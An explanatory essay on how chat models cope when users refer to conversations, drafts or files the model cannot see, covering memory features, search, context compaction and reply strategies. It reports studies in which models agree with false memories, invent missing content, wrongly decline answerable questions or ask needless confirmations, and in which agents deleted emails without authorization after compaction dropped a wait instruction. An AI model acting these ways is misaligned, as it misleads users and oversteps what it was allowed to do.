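Limits on memory can hide a conversation that took place. Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory and limits searches to chats within one project or to chats outside all projects. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* describes a similar option in ChatGPT, which lets a user set a new project to draw only on its own chats. If a user makes a plan with the model inside such a project and later asks about it in an ordinary chat, the plan exists but the model cannot find it.

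Claude's free plan has memory but no search of past chats. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics in memory. A free user who worked out a diet for a medical condition with Claude last week may have to explain it again, even though the old chat is still in their history.

Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported in late August that temporary chats in ChatGPT could now use saved memories. A user in a temporary chat can therefore refer to something from an ordinary chat, but an ordinary chat can't draw on a temporary one unless the user saves it. Under Google's 72-hour rule, the company can hold a conversation that its model can't use in the next chat.

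Deleting a chat can remove more or less than the user expects. Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes documents created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, so a user who clears out old chats may later ask Gemini to shorten a draft that no longer exists. In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. The model may then have a note that the user wants to launch in March, but no conversation to check it against.

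### "The bug" as a reason to search

OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history when context from it is likely to help, not for every response. A model with a search tool therefore has to judge from the request whether a search is worthwhile.

Anthropic has written instructions for when Claude should look through past chats. It publishes most of its system prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that it had left out the parts about tools for Claude 4, so he had to rely on leaked copies for those. Adversa AI's *Claude 4.5 original system prompt* (2026), another unofficial copy, lists wordings that should make Claude search past chats. Some of these appear below, each with another possible reading.

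| Cue | Examples from the prompt | What else the user might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mention of a chat | "continue our conversation about..." | A conversation with a different chatbot |
| Past tense | "you suggested", "we decided" | Something earlier in the current chat |
| Possessive | "my project", "our approach" | A project they are mentioning for the first time |
| Definite article | "the bug", "the strategy" | A bug in code they have just pasted |

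The list also includes references to time, such as "yesterday", and pronouns that have nothing to refer to. According to the prompt, missing these cues "forces users to repeat themselves".

Many of these wordings also trigger presuppositions. In van der Sandt's terms, a memory feature gives the model more places to look for an antecedent before it has to create one.

The cues are not equally strong. "You suggested" refers to an earlier exchange with the model, so if the current chat contains no suggestion, the user must have another chat in mind or be mistaken. "My project" can mention a project for the first time, just as "my sister" can mention a sister for the first time. If a model searched past chats whenever a user wrote "my" or "the", it would waste time and might bring back irrelevant old material.

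In the April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to check for a suitable tool before concluding that it can't access past conversations (*System Prompts*, 2026). When Willison asked Claude to list its tools, the list included "conversation_search" and "recent_chats" (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*).

In the April prompt, by contrast, a missing attachment is an example of when Claude should ask the user first. That makes sense if the file is only on the user's computer, because searching old chats won't find it. The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) likewise includes a warning that a request may imply a file the user forgot to upload. These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so developers who build on Claude through the API have to supply their own search tool and instructions.

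### What an empty search shows

Suppose a user writes "as we discussed" in a new chat, and the model searches past conversations and finds nothing. The likelihood that the discussion took place depends on how often users are right when they refer to earlier discussions and how often the search misses a real one.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 90% of these references are to real chats. When the chat is real, the search finds it 80% of the time. When there is no such chat, the search wrongly returns some other chat 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the results would be:

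| | Search returns a chat | Search returns nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat took place | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| It did not | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the search comes back empty in 275, and the chat took place in 180 of those. An empty search therefore lowers the probability that the chat took place from 90% to about 65% (180/275), so the user is still more likely to be right than wrong.

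When a search of past conversations finds nothing, a model can always accurately say "I can't find that conversation", whereas "We never discussed this" would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time.

An empty result would bring the probability that the chat took place below 50% only if the search found more than about 89% of real chats. If it found 95%, the probability would be 32%. A second search can help only if it could find chats that the first one missed. If the two searches missed chats independently, two empty results would bring the probability down to about 29%. Searching again with different words might find a chat in which the user said "launch" instead of "rollout", but repeated searches won't find a chat in a closed-off project.

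Few figures have been published on how often search finds a past chat. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores for factual recall, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Those scores measure whether ChatGPT correctly uses facts about the user, not whether it finds a particular chat. If search succeeded at the 2025 rate, an empty result would leave a 75% chance that the chat took place. At the 2026 rate, the chance would be 62%.

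The starting figure of 90% matters even more. If only half of such references were to real chats, which might happen when many requests come from testers, the probability that the chat was real would be about 17% after an empty search.

The same reasoning applies to a product with no memory at all. The model can be certain that it doesn't have access to the discussion, but a blank chat is no evidence that the discussion never happened, because the chat would be blank either way. The probability therefore stays at 90%.

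### Agreeing about things nobody said

Finding a chat seems much more conclusive. In the example, over 99% of the searches that returned something (720 of 725) were for real chats. But that depends on the search rarely returning the wrong chat, and on the model detecting the error when it does.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to false claims about the past. It uses long conversations between pairs of people, held over many sessions, and treats one person as the user and the other as the assistant. For 200 of its 1,700 questions, a language model invented plausible but false versions of the user's memories and asked about them. A good reply rejects the false memory instead of going along with it.

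Another language model graded each reply from 0 (complete agreement with the falsehood) to 1 (complete resistance). The table shows average grades multiplied by 100, so a score of 26 doesn't mean that 26% of replies resisted. The "false facts" column comes from a separate set of 100 questions containing factual errors. The last column gives the range across four memory systems.

| Model | False facts, no memory | False memories, no memory | False memories, with memory |
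|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 68.5 | 22.2–26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 26.4 | 14.0–17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 36.8 | 16.7–26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 33.9 | 18.5–25.8 |

Even without memory, three of the four models scored below 40 on false memories, although all four scored above 80 on false facts. A model's training doesn't help it identify a false memory, just as it doesn't help with a missing file. The model has to detect that it has no record of the event and respond accordingly, which these models usually didn't do.

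Memory made the scores worse in all 16 combinations of model and memory system. This is surprising, because a model with records could compare the user's claim with what was said. One possible reason is that the false memories were variations on real ones. Suppose a user went camping with her sister and then asks about a camping trip with her brother. The search finds the real trip, and the model may take it as confirmation without noticing that the companion is different.

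Memory also seems to make models more agreeable in general. GPT-4o mini's score on false facts fell from 81 to between 38 and 44 when it had memory. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, models attended more than twice as much to retrieved memories as to the user's question. This is consistent with memory causing the agreement but doesn't prove it.

They also found that the memory systems returned plenty of entries for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The 5% rate of false matches in the example may therefore be far too low for systems that return their closest entries, however poor the match. The model then has to reject the bad ones. If it failed to do so half the time when no such chat had taken place, a match would raise the probability that the chat was real only from 90% to about 94%. If it failed 80% of the time, which is as often as the search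 finds real chats, a match would leave the probability at 90%.

The models in this comparison are well behind today's best models, so the scores may not apply to current products. The questions are also synthetic, and each one stands alone, so the user never gets to correct a first reply. The difference between scores with and without memory is more informative, because the models and questions stayed the same. Hu and colleagues tried several fixes that filtered or condensed the retrieved memories. The strongest fix raised scores on the whole benchmark by up to 20%, but often made the models worse at using memories they needed, by up to 8.5%.

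### When the memory itself is wrong

Some tests of long-term memory include questions that the earlier conversations can't answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, studied why memory systems answer such questions anyway. They traced mistakes on LoCoMo, the same collection of conversations that Hu and colleagues used, to the earliest step that had gone wrong, which could be writing to memory, retrieving from it, or composing the answer.

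When a model answered a question it should have declined, 97.7% of the errors began at the writing step, where the software stored something that the conversation didn't support. When the conversation contained the answer but the model got it wrong, 63.8% of the errors began at retrieval.

The 97.7% is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often models answered questions they should have declined. The method also makes it likely that errors will be attributed to writing to memory. If a question has no answer, retrieval can't miss the correct entry because there isn't one. And because each error is assigned to its earliest cause, it is attributed to a bad entry even if the model should have doubted that entry later. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to answer only from memory won't prevent made-up answers if the memory contains made-up entries.

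A memory system can save false entries when it generalizes carelessly. In an example from Ha and colleagues, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system saves the claim that ibuprofen works for headaches, without the warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. If the user later asks whether to take ibuprofen, the model retrieves a memory that supports a dangerous answer.

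Ha and colleagues built MemGuard, a system that stores facts, events and rules separately so that one is less likely to turn into another. On HaluMem, a test of hallucination in memory systems, MemGuard scored 89.53% for avoiding hallucination, which they report as a 28.27% improvement. It scored 71.49% for updating memories correctly, so keeping memories current remained difficult even with this design.

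Updates can introduce errors of their own. OpenAI's dreaming process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should be over. This usually helps, since ChatGPT will stop suggesting restaurants in Singapore. But the user may never have said that they went, and if they cancelled the trip without mentioning it, ChatGPT's memory will include a trip that never happened.

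An error like this can affect many later chats. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, give the example of a stored claim that Alice graduated in 2015, when the year given in the conversation was 2012. The false entry is as relevant and recent as a correct one would be, so a better search will retrieve it just as reliably.

Zhang and Li tried checking each fact before saving it. A model rates how well the conversation supports the fact five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software saves the fact only if the average is at least 0.7. To test the check, they planted errors so that exactly half of the candidate facts were false. The check reduced the share of false entries from 50% to 34.1% and 36.7% on two sets based on real conversations, and to 1.2% on a simpler synthetic set.

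The real conversations are the better guide, and about a third of the entries saved from them were still false. The check also missed many correct facts, saving only 58% of them on one of these sets. Both sets were small, with 50 and 41 pairs of true and false facts. The 50% starting point was part of the design, so it is not an estimate of how many false entries ordinary products contain.

### Why a matching entry may be weak evidence

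Memory across conversations can make a user's mistaken reference look confirmed. Suppose a user wrongly writes, "As we agreed, the launch is in March," and the model accepts this. The memory feature then saves a note that the user and the model agreed on a March launch. A week later, the user asks about the agreement in a new chat, and the model finds the note. The note looks like independent support for the user's claim, but it was based only on the user's earlier mistake.

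A check like Zhang and Li's might not catch this error, because the entry has support in its source. The conversation contains a statement that the two had agreed on March, but no evidence of the original agreement.

How much a note should count as evidence of an agreement depends on how often similar notes appear when no agreement was made. Suppose the model finds such a note after 60% of real agreements and 30% of imagined ones. If the agreement had a 50% chance of being real before the search, finding the note raises that to 67%. If notes were equally common in both cases, finding one would leave the probability at 50%.

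The original chat is much better evidence than a saved memory because it shows who said what. A model that finds the chat can check whether it and the user agreed on March or the user only later spoke as if they had. Anthropic says Claude links to the original chats when it refers to them. ChatGPT can list the sources of personal details below a reply, though OpenAI warns the list may be incomplete. If the user has deleted the chat, a memory may be all that is left, and neither the user nor the model can check where it came from.

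## What happens when the material was there but has dropped out of view?

A model can lose access to material in the middle of a chat, even if the user deletes nothing. The user's "my first draft" then refers to something real that the model can no longer read. There are four common ways this happens:

- **Truncation:** the software cuts off the oldest messages when the context window fills up.
- **Compaction:** the summary of older messages keeps the gist but loses the wording.
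- **Excerpts:** the software gives the model only the parts of a long file that a search returns.
- **Failed uploads:** the software passes on a file's name without its contents.

### One paragraph, lost in two ways

Suppose a user is writing a grant proposal with a model whose context window holds 200,000 tokens. The session begins with hidden instructions, which take up 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with its coding tool Claude Code. The other figures here are illustrative. The user then pastes a first draft of 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens.

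| Step | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| First draft | 1,200 | 5,400 |
| Discussion of the first draft | 14,600 | 20,000 |
| Source documents | 120,000 | 140,000 |
| Second draft and discussion | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| Third draft and discussion | 18,000 | 198,000 |
| One more source document | 12,000 | 210,000 |

The user now writes, "Restore the second paragraph of my first draft." The session is 10,000 tokens over the limit.

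OpenAI's API offers two ways to handle this, according to the reference text quoted in *Conversations API*, a thread on the company's developer forum. By default, the request fails with an error. If the developer chooses "auto", the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Here it would drop the first draft and the discussion of it, leaving 194,200 tokens of input and room for a 5,800-token reply.

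Compaction happens earlier, at 90% to 95% of the window in most coding tools, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. At a 90% threshold, the software would compact after the discussion of the second draft, replacing everything except the hidden instructions with a summary. If the summary takes 3,000 tokens, the input is 37,200 tokens long when the user asks for the paragraph.

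| | After truncation | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Gone | Perhaps a sentence about it |
| Second draft | Complete | Perhaps a sentence about it |
| Third draft | Complete | Complete |
| Likely mistake | Restoring a paragraph from the second draft | Writing a new paragraph from the gist |

If truncation removes only the first draft, the oldest draft the model can see is the second, which it could easily mistake for the first. Its reply would then contain a real paragraph from the wrong draft, and a check for made-up text wouldn't catch the error.

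After compaction, the summary might record that the paragraph argued for a spring launch. The model could write a good paragraph making that argument, but the wording would be new. It would be inventing if it called this the restored paragraph, but not if it said it had written a replacement from a summary.

The summary has little room for the original wording. It replaces 175,800 tokens with 3,000, so if every part of the session got an equal share, the whole first draft would get about 20 tokens. The summarizing model could copy the draft in full, using 40% of the summary, but when it writes the summary, nobody has yet asked for the draft back. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) says more generally that what survives depends on the summarizer's judgment at that moment, which may not match what the model needs later.

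Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns word for word, but this wouldn't preserve a draft from the start of the session. If the user had saved that draft as a file, an agent with access to the folder could reopen it. But if the agent had since saved the second draft over it, reopening the file would lead to the same mistake as truncation.

A truncated conversation may still show that something is missing. In an example from OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a customer reports a blinking red light on a laptop, says that it is an overheating MacBook Pro, and then sends three more messages about firmware and error codes. If the software keeps only the last three user messages and the replies to them, the conversation begins with "Firmware v1.0.3; still failing." This is clearly not the original opening, but the remaining messages don't mention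 the light or the type of computer. A model that received "So what about the red light?" could tell that earlier messages were missing, but not what they contained.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction can still be better than running out of context. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) partly credits compaction for GPT-5.2-Codex's results on long cybersecurity exercises, where the model could keep making progress instead of breaking down when its context window filled.

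Researchers have mostly studied whether summaries preserve the user's instructions. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary is missing from later ones too.

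Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. If so, a paragraph that the user has cut from a proposal is at high risk of being lost, because work on the later drafts doesn't depend on it.

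*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier losses. The researchers inserted an instruction at the start of a transcript of about 100,000 tokens, had a model or a simpler program compact the transcript, and checked whether the instruction survived. On average, only 17% of the instructions did. Keeping just the five most recent turns preserved almost none, as one would expect, since the instructions came at the start.

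The gap between 81% and 17% probably has several causes. The inserted instructions were unrelated to the surrounding conversation, many of the transcripts were separate conversations joined together, and most of the compactors were small or open models. When Wang and colleagues used instructions that already appeared in coding tasks, no compactor kept more than 28.6%, so artificial instructions can't be the whole explanation.

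Retention fell as inputs got longer. On one set of agent transcripts, it reached about 90% with 10,000-token inputs. At 100,000 tokens, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b kept at most 38%, however the user phrased the instruction. The compacted text stayed about the same length, so each part of a longer conversation got less space.

Neither study tested whether a user could recover the exact wording of a draft. Recovering exact wording is probably harder than keeping an instruction, which can survive as a short paraphrase.

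A summary can change what a request refers to, as in an inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. An agent had to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." After the session was compacted into a summary, the agent received a scripted message to continue, which didn't authorize any deletions. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

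In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions, which left the agent with the wrong task to continue. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so some agents ignored the instruction even when they could see it.

### A file in excerpts, or in name only

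A long file can be only partly visible to the model from the moment the user uploads it. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text in the context window, starting from the beginning if there is only one document. It also sends all the text to a search index and retrieves relevant passages when the user asks a question. OpenAI warns that these details may change.

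Under these rules, the last 40,000 tokens of a 150,000-token report reach the model only if the search returns them. A question about pensions may well bring up the right passage, because the passage probably contains the word. A request to "summarize the final chapter" is harder to search for because it identifies the text by position, so the search may return pages that merely mention chapters.

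Excerpts are also better evidence of what a document contains than of what it omits. A single passage can show that the report mentions a pension deficit, but ruling out any mention requires excerpts that cover the whole report.

When an upload fails, the model may receive even less of the material. One user of a chat service complained that models could lose an attached file after only two exchanges, and that only one model seemed to stop and ask for it again. Another said that the service had turned a long pasted text into a file and given the model only information about the file. The model replied that it could see the title but not the contents. These complaints illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

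A file name may make a model more likely to invent content, as the attachment line did in the Stanford study of missing images, though that study didn't test file names. A name like "Northern sales Q3.pdf" also gives the model a region, a period and a subject to write about.

### Longer windows and the cost of saying no

A context window of a million tokens would hold the whole grant proposal session, so the model could find the first draft and copy the paragraph. If the user had never pasted in a first draft, the model could check the complete conversation and find that the reference was mistaken.

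But a long window helps only if the software uses it. An example in OpenAI's compaction guide starts compacting at 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window. Salle and colleagues found that compacting at anywhere from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the task scores of two models with million-token windows. Developers who look only at such scores therefore have little reason to delay compaction. Anthropic also recommends keeping the active context small because replies get worse as a conversation grows.

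When all the text stays in view, the model has more to read before it can report that something isn't there. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. Software generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew exactly what they left out. Some questions concerned people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others concerned details missing from a particular document. The table shows how often four of the models made up an answer at the settings where each did so least.

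| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model made up answers about 25% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested did so more than 10% of the time, but Roig could test only 11 models at that length. Four of the five models with the lowest rates at 128,000 tokens were not among them, so the result may overstate how often the best open models make up answers at 200,000.

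Newer models did much better in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Across 5,760 replies to questions about facts the text didn't contain, no model invented an answer. Two of the five were open-weight Qwen models, so the difference between open and closed models can't explain why these results were better than Roig's. The newer models or the more orderly text might explain it.

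Eliav acknowledges that a model can avoid inventing answers by declining every question. This is a real concern, because models often declined another set of questions even though the text contained the correct information. These questions asked them to confirm a wrong fact, such as that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave its width as 412,000.

| Model | Declined at 2,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 512,000 |
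|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 90% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 36% | Not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 15% | Not tested |

Models also sometimes declined simple questions whose answers were in the text. When given 512,000 tokens of text formatted with headings and bullet points, Sonnet 5 answered 67% of the questions correctly and wrongly replied that it had insufficient information to about 25%. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered at least 93% correctly at the same length in every format, so long inputs don't inevitably cause this problem.

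False denials make "I can't find it" much weaker evidence that the material is missing. Suppose again that 90% of users' references are correct, that the whole conversation is in the window, and that the model always reports missing material as missing. If it also fails to find 1% of the material that is there, it will respond "I can't find it" to 109 of 1,000 requests, and the material will be there in 9 of those cases, or 8%. If it fails to find 25%, it will respond that way 325 times, and the material will be there in 225 cases, or 69%.

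A single unusual name in an encyclopedia is also easier to find than a "first draft" among several versions of the same text. Neither study tested requests for an earlier draft, so these rates are at best a rough guide to how models handle such requests.

### What the user can't see on the screen

In the grant proposal example, the first draft is still on the user's screen. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing tool Inspect, explains that compaction in Inspect changes only the model's input and keeps the full history. A user who scrolls up and finds the draft could reasonably conclude that the model can read it too.

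The reply doesn't show whether the model can still see the original text. The model might say "I don't see your first draft" because the draft was cut off, because a summary replaced it, or because the model failed to find it in text it still has. If the model returns a fluent paragraph instead, that paragraph could come from the original, a later draft or a summary. The user can compare it with the draft on the screen, but many people ask for a paragraph back to avoid searching for it.

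Developers may not know what was dropped either. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that isn't meant for people to read, so an application can't display it and let the user look for the missing paragraph. In *Documentation issues*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks for each response to include a count of the tokens used and, if anything was truncated, a warning.

ChatGPT displays an error when a user reaches a storage limit, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. There is a separate limit on how many files a user can upload in a given period, and ChatGPT doesn't show how much of it remains. Neither the error nor a count of remaining uploads would show whether the model has received a particular file's text.

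To tell the four cases apart, a user would need different information for each.

| What happened | What the screen may show | What the user would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The whole conversation | The oldest message the model can still read |
| Compaction | The whole conversation | The summary, and which messages it replaced |
| Excerpts from a file | The file's name | The passages the model received for this answer |
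| Failed upload | The same file name | Whether any text arrived, and how much |

Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a command that estimates how many tokens each category of content takes up in the context window, including messages, tool results and the compaction summary. In the grant proposal session, it could show the user that a 3,000-token summary had replaced most of the conversation. The user would still have to read the summary to find out whether it contained their second paragraph.

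## What should a model do when the material is missing?

Suppose a user types "Tighten the cover letter I sent you" into a chat that contains no letter. The table lists six replies the model could write.

| Reply | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Invent a letter | "Here's a tighter version: Dear Ms Alvarez, In six years at Harland Foods I cut delivery times by a fifth..." |
| Flag and ask | "I don't see a cover letter in this chat. Could you paste it in?" |
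| Search first, then ask | "I searched your past chats and couldn't find a cover letter. Could you paste it in?" |
| Give general advice | "Most cover letters improve if you cut the first sentence and keep to one achievement per paragraph." |
| Write a labelled sample | "I can't see your letter, so here is a made-up one, before and after cutting, to show what I'd do." |
| Refuse | "I'm unable to help with this request." |

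A user who never worked at Harland Foods will immediately see that the letter is invented. But a model with a memory feature may have access to the user's real employer and job title, and could write a letter using true facts. The user might mistake it for an edited version of their own and not notice that the paragraph explaining a career gap is missing.

The general advice contains nothing false, but on its own it suggests that the model read the letter and found those faults in it. The refusal is worse, because the user doesn't learn that the letter is missing and may think the model won't discuss the subject.

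Searching for the letter takes a few seconds if the model has a tool for it. If the search succeeds, the reply should identify the letter ("I shortened your letter to Northgate Museum from 3 March"), because job applicants usually have several. If it fails, the model can report only that it can't find the letter, since the user may still have sent one. A labelled sample helps someone who wants to see what tightening looks like, but a user with a letter ready to paste has to scroll past it.

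The best default is to search for the material if possible, then tell the user it's missing and ask for it. The model can also propose an answer to the question it would otherwise ask next: "I don't see a cover letter in this chat. If you paste it in, I'll cut it to about 250 words, unless you'd like another length." The user then has to send only one more message.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

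OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that under the Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. A model also shouldn't claim to have saved or forgotten something unless it knows that it has.

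Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model that receives an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and seek clarification as needed. Covering the possible readings would help if the user had sent two cover letters, since the model could shorten both, but not if the user had sent none.

Other changes to the Spec are more relevant to missing material. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Honesty is also one of the five core values in the October version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. A model that writes "Here's a tighter version" of a letter it never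 received is not being truthful about what it did.

Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model that can't carry out an instruction should state the problem explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions, refusing only if there is no way to proceed. If the user had also asked for a short email to go with the cover letter, the model would point out that the letter is missing and still write the email. Mowshowitz judges the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, so this procedure probably still applies.

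Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character more than rules of action, as Mowshowitz points out, but it is strict about honesty. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions on purpose, even with statements that are technically true. Claude could create such an impression by presenting general advice about cover letters as feedback on a letter it hasn't seen.

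Claude's system prompts contain more practical instructions. In the prompt of 16 April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that users who leave out minor details usually want an attempt, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable" without the missing information, and it should try to keep to one question per reply. Anthropic also warns that a user's message may imply that an image is present when the user forgot to upload it, so "Claude has to check for itself."

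The two companies give different reasons for asking. OpenAI, in Cornelißen's summary, mentions cost and sensitivity, whereas Anthropic's April criterion is whether Claude can answer at all. Both would have a model ask for the missing cover letter. But these documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. They also leave open how serious a mistake has to be to justify a question.

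### Thirty minutes against one

Suppose a user doesn't notice that a model has invented the missing material, and loses 30 minutes if the invention is wrong. Answering a question from the model would have taken one minute. If *p* is the chance that the invention is wrong, the user loses 30*p* minutes on average, which is less than one minute only if *p* is below 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. More generally, inventing saves the user time on average only if the chance of being wrong is smaller than the time needed to answer the question divided by the time lost to a mistake.

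The cover letter calculation needs a small adjustment because the user will probably notice an invented letter. If they catch nine out of ten, at two minutes each, and lose 30 minutes over the tenth, a wrong letter wastes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 minutes on average. The model could then be wrong up to 21% of the time before asking became the better choice. An invented letter is practically certain to be wrong, so asking is still clearly better.

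The next table applies the rule to three other requests, again with illustrative figures.

| Request | Guess | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much notice does the attached contract require?" (no contract) | 30 days | 40% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| "Finish my letter to [company name]" | A company's name | Over 99% | 30 minutes | About 30 minutes | 1 minute |
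| "Use our usual tone" | Friendly and plain | 40% | 2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 1 minute |

Thirty days is a common notice period, so the guess about the contract could well be right, but guessing still takes, on average, twelve times as much of the user's time as asking. Thirty minutes is also a low estimate of the time lost to a wrong guess. If a wrong guess made the user miss a deadline and pay another month's fee, worth ten hours of their time, guessing would make sense only if the model was wrong less than once in 600 times.

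When a request for a letter contains an unfilled slot such as "[company name]", the model can write the letter without guessing the name or asking for it first. It can leave the placeholder in and mention it in one sentence. If the company's name appears elsewhere in the chat, the model can fill it in.

Tone is the only case in the table where guessing is the best option, because the user can tell from the first paragraph whether the tone is right. Guessing would no longer be the best option if the text were going out to 5,000 customers before anyone checked it.

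A model should say when it has guessed, even if guessing wastes little of the user's time on average. "I can't see any earlier examples, so I've kept this friendly and plain" takes perhaps five seconds to read. If that sentence lets the user catch a mistake that would otherwise waste 30 minutes, including it saves time on average as long as the guess is wrong more than once in 360 times.

The rule also depends on a decent estimate of *p*, and a model inclined to invent may be too sure of its guesses. The rule is therefore probably more useful to people who write instructions for a model than to the model itself. These writers can decide in advance that the model should always ask about contracts but seldom needs to ask about tone.

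### Questions nobody needed

A model should check its input for the file and ask only when the file is missing. If one of 1,000 requests that mention a file arrives without it, a model that checks first has to ask only once. Asking "Did you attach the file?" every time would take up 1,000 minutes of users' time to prevent a single 30-minute mistake, and letting the model invent the contents would be better than that.

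But a model that checks can also wrongly report a file as missing, and each false alarm wastes a minute of the user's time. At a false alarm rate of about 2.9%, the wasted minutes cancel out the benefit of catching the one missing file. The models that Eliav tested on very long texts falsely denied having information much more often than that, although a whole file should be easier to notice than one fact in an encyclopedia.

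Some gaps are intentional. A job applicant may write "[company name]" in a cover letter because they plan to send it to twenty employers or don't want to tell a chatbot where they are applying. A developer might ask a model to improve the wording of "Translate this letter into French: {customer_letter}". The placeholder is part of the text the developer wants to improve, so a model that asks for the customer's letter has misunderstood the request.

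In its card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a deceptive behaviour, which it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. "Deceptive" is an odd label, since the behaviour is mostly a nuisance. If the user has just asked the model to shorten a letter and the letter is there, "Shall I go ahead and shorten the letter?" is an unnecessary confirmation. Saying "I don't see the letter" when it is missing is different, but a grader that simply counted questions would penalize both.

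Asking the user for less context can help. GPT-5.4 was weaker at seeking context in health conversations, but OpenAI found it more precise when it already had enough information.

A model can avoid much of this trade-off by pointing out the gap and doing whatever work doesn't depend on the missing material. The standard that Hao and colleagues set for their benchmark would require a model that receives two of three articles to refrain from the analysis altogether, which seems too strict for ordinary use. Someone who reads "Article 3 is missing, but here is how the other two compare" gets part of what they wanted and knows what to send.

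Partial work matters even more in long jobs, because a question can delay the work for hours if the user has gone to bed. If an agent has to translate 40 documents overnight and one is missing, it shouldn't stop and wait until morning. It can translate the other 39 and state at the top of its report which document was missing.

### When nobody can answer

Many requests come from programs. An employer's software might send 10,000 job applications to a model overnight and ask for each applicant's years of experience, as a whole number, based on the cover letter. Suppose one letter failed to upload. If the model replies "Could you paste the letter in?", the software will either stop with an error or save that sentence in the applicant's record.

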